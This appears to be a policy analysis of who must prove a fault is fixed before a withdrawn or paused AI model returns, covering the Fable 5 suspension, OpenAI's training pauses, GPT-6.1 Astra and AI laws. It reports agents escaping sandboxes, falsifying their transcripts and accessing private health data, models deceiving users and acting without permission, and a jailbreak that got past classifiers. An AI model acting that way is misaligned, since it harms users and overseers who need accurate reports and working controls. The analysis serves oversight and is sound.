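The official could let the company release the repaired coding assistant to 5% of its customers for a month. Limiting the release has no advantage by itself, because it reduces the expected harm and the benefits in the same proportion. It is worthwhile if the jobs those customers give the assistant reveal faults that the tests would miss, or if the company chooses customers who would lose little from a false report. A limited release is much less suitable for a powerful model that evades monitoring, because one copy in the wrong place might do most of the damage that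 a full release would.

### Models that the developer keeps using

After a developer withdraws a model from sale, its staff may keep using it. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was testing, not from a customer. Gan distinguishes the danger of using a model from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause in development stops only the danger from training, and withdrawing a model from the public removes only part of the danger from use.

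The official should therefore apply the rule separately to public and internal use, because the fault is equally likely to remain in both, but the harm it could do and the harm from waiting differ. The coding assistant could safely return to its maker's own engineers first if they compare every report with the logs, and the work they give it would provide useful evidence about whether the fault is fixed. But if the engineers use it to run safety tests on its successor, one false report inside the company could be worse than thousands outside it.

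A powerful model that evades monitoring may be more dangerous inside the company than outside. It could have access to the code that trains other models, and the developer may have fewer safeguards on its own staff's use than on its customers'. Keeping the model from the public would then leave most of the risk in place. It could even increase the risk, because the computing power used to serve customers would become available for internal research. It is probably safest to let researchers study the model in a sealed environment and to stop all other internal use until they have dealt with the fault.

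### Where the two sides disagree

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the best case for speed. It considers the development of AI far more capable than people from the standpoint of everyone now alive. Bostrom compares developing it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For example, if a person with 40 years left could expect 1,400 after a successful launch, maximising life expectancy would justify a risk of death of up to 97%.

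Critics find this repugnant. The same calculation would justify killing 97% of the population so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he left out other important factors, including what follows if the aim is to minimise the risk to humanity's survival.

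But even Bostrom's argument doesn't rule out a short wait over a known fault. Suppose that withholding one model for a month would delay a cure for every disease by a month, an assumption about as favourable to speed as possible. About 5 million people die in a month and would miss the cure. If the fault could kill all 8 billion people, D/H is about 0.06%, so a month's wait is worthwhile if it would remove a risk of extinction greater than about 1 in 1,600. Bostrom also thinks the best plan in many cases is to develop such AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

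The best argument for waiting is that the official can end a wait on any day, while nobody can reverse a permanent loss of control over AI. Tests may also be unable to show that a model has stopped evading its monitoring, so the estimate of q may stay high however many tests the model passes. Counting future generations strengthens the case. *The standard case for delaying AI* explains that the usual argument for delay treats what people alive today would lose by waiting as negligible beside humanity's survival. Taken that far, though, the argument would justify waiting forever, since no evidence could make q small enough. It also overlooks Sunstein's point that waiting can be dangerous.

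The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether to count people who don't exist yet, and no test will settle that question. They also disagree about how likely the fault is to cause irreversible harm before anyone notices, how quickly a less careful rival would catch up, and how much another month of work would reduce the risk.

Gan regards the productivity of safety research as the central unknown. In his scenario, a lab that devotes all its computing power to safety research halves the danger every 2.9 months. If the research were less than 57% as productive, the lab could not keep the risk below his limit under any policy without falling more than a year behind. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. For ordinary repairs, a developer could start measuring something similar now by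 recording how often an extra month of testing finds a fault that earlier tests missed.

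## Who had to prove what when AI models were withdrawn or paused?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the US government forced two AI models off the market, OpenAI paused its own training more than once and withheld a finished model, and the state of Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models. Each time, someone had to decide what evidence would justify continuing. Hardly anyone had written rules for this, so the burden of proof depended mostly on who had the power to switch the model off.

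### Claude Fable 5

A government took Claude Fable 5 out of use over concerns that users could get around its protections and have it help them attack computer systems, then let it return after the company had made a change. The case concerned a safeguard against misuse, not a misalignment, but a regulator might handle misalignments the same way.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a small group of trusted organisations could use, for cyber defence. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting the model that bypasses its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write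 code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and issued an export-control order on 12 June.

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology. This order barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The software developer Willison (2026) ran a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute, and the model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. The order was also poorly suited to the problem, because an American could have used the jailbreak as easily as anyone else. It stopped Americans only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish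 them from foreign users.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic had to work out which report had probably prompted the order. A company that has to guess the objection may repair the wrong thing. The FDA, by contrast, must give a company written reasons for a clinical hold. Officials sometimes have good reason to keep quiet about a security flaw, however, and this complaint comes from the company they acted against.

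Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak hadn't given anybody a new ability. It tested less capable models and found that several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also asked eight models for the demonstration of how to exploit one, and all eight could produce it. This is a good answer to the claim that the demonstration itself was dangerous, but the government could reply that it was worried about what else the technique might unlock. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities, which may be right, but the comparison with weaker models can't establish it.

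Anthropic also objected to the standard, arguing that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model whenever somebody found one would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The objection that a demand for proof amounts to a ban is a familiar one, and it is stronger here than it usually is for a known fault. Anthropic had said when it released Fable 5 that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. A workable rule would have to specify how much jailbreaking is tolerable, and according to Anthropic, nobody had specified this.

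Although it disputed the danger, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that recognises the reported technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. But if 1% of attempts get through and the attempts are independent, a persistent attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it monitors use of the model to shut down successful attacks. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so a different technique might still work.

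The new classifier also produces more false alarms, interrupting more routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. A classifier that blocked every request would stop 100% of attacks, so a regulator needs to know the rate of false alarms as well as whether the jailbreak still works. Anthropic didn't give that rate in its announcement.

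The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that verdict covers the old safeguards too, as Anthropic's wording suggests, the tests don't explain why the government lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, with the government's approval. That version had fewer safeguards, but it went to a few known users rather than to the public.

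Anthropic therefore bore the burden of persuasion in practice, because its models stayed off until the government was satisfied. If Anthropic's account is complete, the government had almost no burden of production.

Anthropic wants an agreed standard for next time, and is drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much more an attacker could do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it needs, and how easily other people could obtain it. A similar scale might work for misalignments, perhaps based on how much harm the behaviour does, how many kinds of task it appears in, and whether users would notice it. Governments should be careful about adopting such a scale unchanged, because the companies drafting it make the models it would grade.

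### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026, OpenAI switched its own models off and on again several times. It made the repairs, produced the evidence that they worked, and judged that evidence.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller case from before the longer pauses. Some staff had access to a model that could work on a task for a long time, and it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, worked on the model's alignment, and added a monitor that could pause a session and alert the user. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access.

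Replaying known failures is a sensible test because those situations have already exposed the fault. But this replay tested the monitor, which could have done well even if the model was misbehaving as often as before. It also revealed little about new kinds of failure, which were what had surprised OpenAI in the first place.

The pauses became larger after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to make its research systems harder to break out of and to monitor more of what happened in them. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to "establish more evidence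 of alignment".

OpenAI could end the two-week pause by improving the environment its models operated in, but it had made the large run depend on more evidence about how the models themselves behave. The large run was therefore the better example of a developer taking on a burden of proof for alignment, although almost any new result would count as "more evidence".

The August post also contains a much more precise rule. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule shows that a company can write a complete burden of proof on a small scale, with a demanding standard, a deadline and a default of stopping. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing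 power needed for the work it monitors.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* quotes Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, as saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place". Read literally, that is a low standard, because OpenAI could be confident that it had added safeguards without being confident that they were sufficient. It could also meet the standard while its models still tried to get out.

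OpenAI's evidence came mainly from an exercise in which teams of its AI agents tried to escape from its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, got out of their sealed environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

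The exercise was better evidence than a clean result would have been, because it showed that the attackers could find real holes. It also suggested that there were more to find. The next step would be to repeat the exercise on the repaired systems and see whether the agents found fewer, and OpenAI has since said that it tests its defences this way continuously. Its carefully worded summary of the results, which Asianet Newsable also quotes, reported no way onto the internet that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. There could still be a route that takes some effort, or one that the monitors notice too late.

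OpenAI decided by itself to resume training and announced the decision on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training had already been running for three weeks, so critics could not object beforehand. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate pilot review, and said they had not verified the fixes OpenAI told them it had made. OpenAI may well have made those fixes, but an outside check would have been relatively easy because the people who found the weaknesses already knew how to look for them.

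Most of these repairs were safeguards, and OpenAI has been fairly open about that. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it explains that it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on security, and it believes frontier training should have no live internet access. In safety-case terms, this is a control argument. It is easier to check than a claim that the models would no longer try to escape, and probably wiser to make, but the safeguards don't fix the misalignment.

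### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behaviour, so the case bears more directly on who should prove that a misalignment is gone. The case was separate from the September pause, and OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that Astra wasn't among the models whose training it had stopped.

OpenAI found the problem in its own tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the new model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe (quoted by the commentator thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI had planned to release the model in October (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

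In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain mentions a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from being lazy when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A developer that repairs a model by retraining it to ask permission more often may find that it also gives up more often. Customers will dislike that, which gives the developer a commercial reason to undo part of the repair.

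OpenAI held the model back without being forced to by anyone outside the company, as supporters of putting the burden of proof on developers would want. But the tests clearly showed that the model was worse in two important respects than the one already on sale, and a regulator who had to prove the fault could probably have done so with the same results. The burden of proof matters when the evidence is inconclusive, and this case doesn't show what OpenAI does then.

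OpenAI also gave up fairly little by withholding the model. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which had been available for less than a month, and OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further training. Sam Altman, its chief executive, presented the decision as normal business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. That fits Jensen Huang's view that companies already have reason to hold back a bad product, at least when customers would notice what was wrong with it.

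It is hard to tell how good the model would have had to be. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" and that the bar was extremely high. If the bar was that a new model must be at least as honest as its predecessor, GPT-6.2 Astra also missed it on at least one measure, because it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI released it in November anyway. There may be a good explanation. GPT-6.2 Astra might have improved greatly on GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, or stayed within its authority much better. But unless a developer publishes its threshold before running the tests, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved enough or the developer lowered the threshold.

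### Safety cases for training

At the end of September, OpenAI published the post "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", which describes the evidence and precautions it thinks should accompany reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the proposals.

Several of OpenAI's recommendations deal with difficulties that anyone judging a repair would face. OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block a run. It wants to stop automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, which it once allowed by mistake. It also recommends storing records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter. Such records would have helped the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who found that some agents had falsified their own transcripts.

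OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This is reasonable, but it weakens the plan OpenAI had described in August. If each new level of capability brings new behaviour, then good behaviour in small training runs is limited evidence of how a large one will turn out.

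The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, so they wouldn't have settled whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi, they have the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a training run, and they allow for dissent by having people imagine beforehand how the run might go wrong. He would like the board and members of the technical staff to have a say too, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the power to decide. He also thinks a model's attempt to do something forbidden should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, which seems right if the purpose is to learn whether the model still tends to make such attempts. He likes the list overall but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

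All three people who approve a run work for the company that wants it to go ahead. In its November post, OpenAI added that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The committee is the closest thing to an outside judge, but it would be a more convincing one if OpenAI needed its agreement to proceed.

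### Florida's motion

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to take the decision away from OpenAI. On 28 September he asked a state court for a temporary injunction, an order that binds a party until the court has decided the whole case. He had sued OpenAI and Altman in June, alleging that they aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. The injunction would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval.

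A plaintiff who wants a temporary injunction in Florida normally has to show that it is substantially likely to win the case, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that no other remedy, such as money, would be adequate, and that the order would benefit the public interest. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), Uthmeier argues that the state only has to show a substantial likelihood of success, because it is enforcing a law that expressly authorises injunctions. The usual reasoning behind such an exception is that the legislature has already decided that breaking the law is harmful enough to stop. That reasoning makes good sense for a misleading advertisement but less sense for a halt to AI development, where people disagree mostly about the size of the harm and whether anyone could reverse it.

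Florida might win under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act by showing that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, without showing that any particular misalignment remains. A judge who thought OpenAI's marketing was misleading could order the company to change it, which the motion also requests. But stopping OpenAI from developing new models, as Uthmeier wants, would need a further reason. Thezvi, who is sympathetic to the motion, thinks it conflates quite a lot of things and mentions that some commentators expect problems under the First Amendment's protection of speech.

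Much of the evidence in the state's motion comes from OpenAI's own disclosures about agents that broke out of their environments, and from statements by people close to the company. Paul Christiano, OpenAI's newest board member, wrote that he did not think the company was "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level". Because of such admissions, the state does not have to investigate a company that knows far more than the state does. But developers may disclose less in future if their disclosures can be used against them in lawsuits.

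An incident in Australia provides a better argument for outside approval. According to the motion, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June to a government website containing private healthcare information, and the company didn't learn of it until August. Even an honest developer can't judge whether it has fixed a fault it hasn't noticed. An outside approver might have missed the incident too, but it could have asked how OpenAI would detect one.

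Uthmeier also cited Altman, who had agreed at the United Nations Security Council five days before the motion that companies shouldn't train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that they can keep them under human control. In the brief, quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026), Uthmeier calls the motion a rare request for an injunction that the defendants "have publicly endorsed". That is an exaggeration, because Altman accepted that developers should bear a heavy burden of persuasion but didn't agree that a third party under a Florida court's order should decide whether OpenAI had met it. OpenAI answered that it would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

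OpenAI's written commitment is weaker than Altman's statement. In a post after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised to respond, including by slowing or stopping its work, whenever it finds that going ahead would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". If the evidence about a repaired model were evenly balanced, this commitment would allow training to go ahead because OpenAI wouldn't have found an unacceptable risk, whereas Altman's standard would rule it out because nobody would have made an extremely strong case that the model can be kept under control.

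The judge had not ruled on the motion when FOX 13 reported on it in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, and does not appear to have ruled by early December. OpenAI resumed training three days after Uthmeier filed the motion and released GPT-6.2 Astra while it was pending, so for those two months the lack of a ruling had the same effect as a ruling for OpenAI.

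An injunction would shift the burden of proof from Florida to OpenAI. Once Florida had proved its case, OpenAI would have to satisfy an independent third party before it developed another model. The court would still need to decide who counts as independent and how convincing OpenAI's evidence must be.

| | Claude Fable 5 | OpenAI's training pauses | GPT-6.1 Astra | Florida's motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
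| Problem | Users could bypass a safeguard against misuse | Agents got out of the systems meant to contain them | More deception, and acting without authorisation | Alleged deception of consumers and unsafe development |
| Who raised it | Amazon's researchers, then the US government | Hugging Face in July, OpenAI in September | OpenAI | Florida's attorney general |
| Who had to produce evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | Florida |
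| Who judged it | The US government | OpenAI | OpenAI | A state court, which has apparently not ruled |
| Standard | Unclear | OpenAI's confidence that it had added safeguards | A "bar" with no stated threshold | Substantial likelihood of success, if the court accepts Florida's argument |
| Meanwhile | Nobody could use Fable 5 until 1 July | Some training stopped, and released models stayed in use | The model stayed unreleased, and GPT-6 Astra stayed in use | OpenAI continued to develop and release models |

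## How do AI laws divide the burden among developers, auditors and regulators?

None of the three American states that regulate the most advanced AI models requires a developer to prove it has fixed a known fault before putting the model back into use. They require reports, published plans and, in Illinois, a yearly audit. The European Union goes further. Its officials can take a model off the market, and developers are expected under its Code of Practice to justify releasing a changed model, although the developer still makes the first decision about its own repair.

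### State laws on the most advanced models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Suppose the maker of the coding assistant is that large.

The company wouldn't have to tell the state about the false reports, because the assistant deceives customers rather than its developer. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), deception is a "critical safety incident" only if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke it, and thereby shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. A powerful model that deceived its developer to evade monitoring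 could qualify, and the developer would then have 15 days to report it. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description of it, but it needn't mention a repair.

When the company releases the retrained assistant, it may have to publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. This duty applies only to new or "substantially modified" models, and the company decides what counts as substantial. It can publish the report at the moment of release, so nobody has a chance to object first. The report doesn't have to cover whether the retraining worked, because misreporting a software test is not a catastrophic risk.

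SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer could promise in its framework that any model that evades monitoring will stay out of use until an outside evaluator confirms the repair, and breaking that promise would violate the law. But developers have little reason to promise so much, and they can change the framework as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

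The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that announced a fix that it knew had failed might break this rule, but the state would presumably have to prove that the announcement was misleading. A reasonable statement made in good faith isn't a violation, even if it turns out to be wrong.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, defends starting with a law that generates evidence, because AI changes so quickly that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they act too late. This argument is reasonable for a law about risks in general. It is weaker for a known fault, because an official already knows which evidence would help, such as the old version of the assistant and its logs.

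New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* says the legislature intends "to create more transparency". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law dropped an earlier requirement for outside audits. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. Injured customers can't sue under the Act, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, so enforcement depends on the state.

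New York might still add a rule about repairs without passing another law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March gave the state's financial regulator broad power to write and enforce rules. It is uncertain whether that power extends to keeping a faulty model out of use, and developers would probably contest its use that way.

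### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone furthest of the three. Its law, signed in July 2026, largely copies California's but also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only American AI law with such a requirement. Two members of Congress have circulated a draft bill that would have the federal government license auditors for large developers to hire, and Virginia is studying a similar idea.

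Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor doesn't decide whether the model is safe. If the developer committed in its framework to running 1,000 tests after any retraining, the auditor could confirm that the developer ran them, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to ask whether a faulty model would have passed them too. Because the audit is annual, it might come eleven months after the model returns to use.

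The developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, unredacted, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. An official could use the same access to judge whether a misalignment has been fixed.

A developer that violates the Act can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest the audit requirement covers, the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act also forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in Illinois without paying a fee and filing a document that identifies only the company, its main owners and its contacts.

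California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for recognising expert auditors, which the law calls independent verification organisations. The scheme is voluntary, according to the California State Senate press release, and SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone to hire one of these organisations to release a model.

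SB 813 was originally a much more ambitious bill about the burden of proof than the law that was enacted. It would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a private body had certified their model, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. The enacted law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

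The legislature was probably right to drop the presumption. If the coding assistant had passed an audit before it started misreporting, the presumption would have protected the company just when customers had reason to doubt the audit. But the legislature also dropped a provision in the early drafts that let the certifying body withdraw a certificate from a model that no longer met its requirements.

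### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

The Accord covers repairs in general, whereas the state laws cover only those connected with catastrophic risks. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes text that commits each company to having an internal team and a board committee ensure that issues are "remediated". An outside auditor or evaluator checks whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This leaves people inside the company to judge whether the fault is gone. The Accord also calls for companies to resolve issues "promptly",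 but does not specify what evidence should show that they have.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that such meetings may raise competition-law concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The Accord leaves open whether to turn its commitments into law "over time", and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes many of them.

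### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives officials much more power over a faulty model. It imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of widespread harm from the most capable models. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures.

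The European Commission enforces these duties. It can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. Where necessary, it can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access to the model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

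This division is fairly sensible for a powerful model that evades monitoring. The developer has a heavy burden of production, while the Commission has to substantiate its concern but doesn't have to prove that the model will cause a disaster. The coding assistant's false reports probably wouldn't qualify as a systemic risk unless people relied on it for something much more important than a booking page.

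The Commission can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before ordering anything. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It could therefore close the case on a promise to retrain the model, before anyone knows whether the retraining worked. The Commission could guard against this by including follow-up tests among the commitments.

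The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused and has to show by other means that it meets its obligations. Signatories commit to releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must send a detailed justification to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and include the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

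Discovering that a model evades monitoring would probably undermine the justification. The developer would have to reassess the risks and, if they were no longer acceptable, might have to restrict or withdraw the model. If it then retrained the model, it would have to finish a new assessment before releasing the changed version. This comes close to requiring evidence of a repair before the model returns. But the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable and doesn't need the AI Office's approval to proceed, so the Commission has to intervene if it disagrees.

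### Product liability in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the maker was careless.

Suppose someone uses the coding assistant at home to write a backup program, the assistant falsely reports that it has tested the program, and the program deletes the family's photographs. The user normally has to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the loss. But once the claim looks plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its records of the retraining. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the assistant was defective.

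Even if the company makes full disclosure, the case may be so technically complex that the owner still faces excessive difficulty proving a defect. The owner then only has to show that a defect is likely for the court to presume it. The company can rebut either presumption. The court can also consider an earlier withdrawal when deciding whether the product was defective, so a known fault may count against the company even after a claimed fix.

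A better version doesn't by itself make the old one defective. That matters for repairs, because otherwise every update would look like a confession.

The Directive is less useful to most of the assistant's customers because only individuals can claim compensation, and they can't claim for property or data they use exclusively for work. A restaurant whose booking page breaks therefore gets nothing. The Directive compensates people after they are harmed and doesn't determine whether the company may resume selling the assistant, although the prospect of paying compensation might make the company test more carefully.

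In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that might have helped the restaurant. It would have applied to claims that a company had been at fault, including claims by businesses. In some cases, a court could have presumed that the company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output, but the claimant would still have had to establish the fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

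| Law or agreement | What the developer must show before the model returns | Who can keep the model out of use over the fault |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A transparency report, if the change is substantial | Nobody under this law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Nobody, unless new rules allow it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A transparency report, if the change is substantial; an annual audit covers compliance | Nobody under this law |
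| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing | Nobody |
| White House Accord | Nothing to outsiders | The developer |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | For Code signatories, a justification that systemic risks are acceptable | The European Commission |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nothing, but it may have to answer in court later | Nobody |

Governments can also use laws they wrote for other purposes, such as the export controls in the Fable 5 order or the consumer law in Florida's motion.

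### Faults in unreleased models

Most of these laws do less about faults that appear before release. SB 53, for example, requires a transparency report when a developer makes a model available to others. It also requires large developers to send summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within days.

MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, argue that regulators should oversee development itself. They blame the summer's incidents on badly designed experiments. OpenAI gave its agents all the time and computing power they needed to break out of an environment that couldn't hold them, and didn't monitor them. MacCarthy and Beier don't expect any company to slow down alone, because the companies are racing each other. They want policymakers to oversee how scientifically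 based research protocols are written. These protocols would presumably set conditions an experiment must meet before it starts.

This proposal matters for repairs because the developer has to test a repaired model, and the test itself may be dangerous. A high standard of proof adds to the danger by requiring more tests. For a model that evades monitoring, a protocol might require a sealed environment, live monitoring by a separate system, and a limit on how long the model can try to escape. MacCarthy and Beier acknowledge that a sufficiently powerful model might escape from even the best environment anyone can build today, so some tests may be too dangerous to run.

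A protocol would make the evidence safer to gather and probably better. It wouldn't determine who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, unless it also included a rule about the model's release.

### A credible fault, then an answer

A legislature that wanted such a rule could choose from at least five. To compare them, suppose that the company's evidence again leaves an 83% chance that the coding assistant no longer misreports, and that whoever bears the burden of persuasion must make the official 90% sure.

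Under the first rule, the official must show a credible fault, and the developer must then show that it is gone. For example, the official might send the company a customer's log in which the retrained assistant reported a test it never ran. A result of 83% would not meet the company's burden, so the assistant would stay off sale. The FDA's clinical hold works much like this.

This rule's weakness is that it responds to how noticeable a fault is rather than how serious it is. If the assistant does a million jobs a month and misreports 1 in 10,000, it files about 100 false reports a month. That error rate is a tenth of the 1 in 1,000 the company might have promised, but any of those reports would look like a credible fault. A powerful model that evades monitoring, on the other hand, might never prompt a complaint. The official could ask for evidence about the error rate instead of a single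 example, but would need the company's figures to calculate it.

### A presumption against withheld evidence

A regulator deciding whether a model can return to service could apply the Product Liability Directive's presumption. If the company refused to hand over the old version of the assistant or the records of failed repairs, the regulator would presume that the misreporting remained. The company could rebut the presumption, most easily by producing the withheld evidence.

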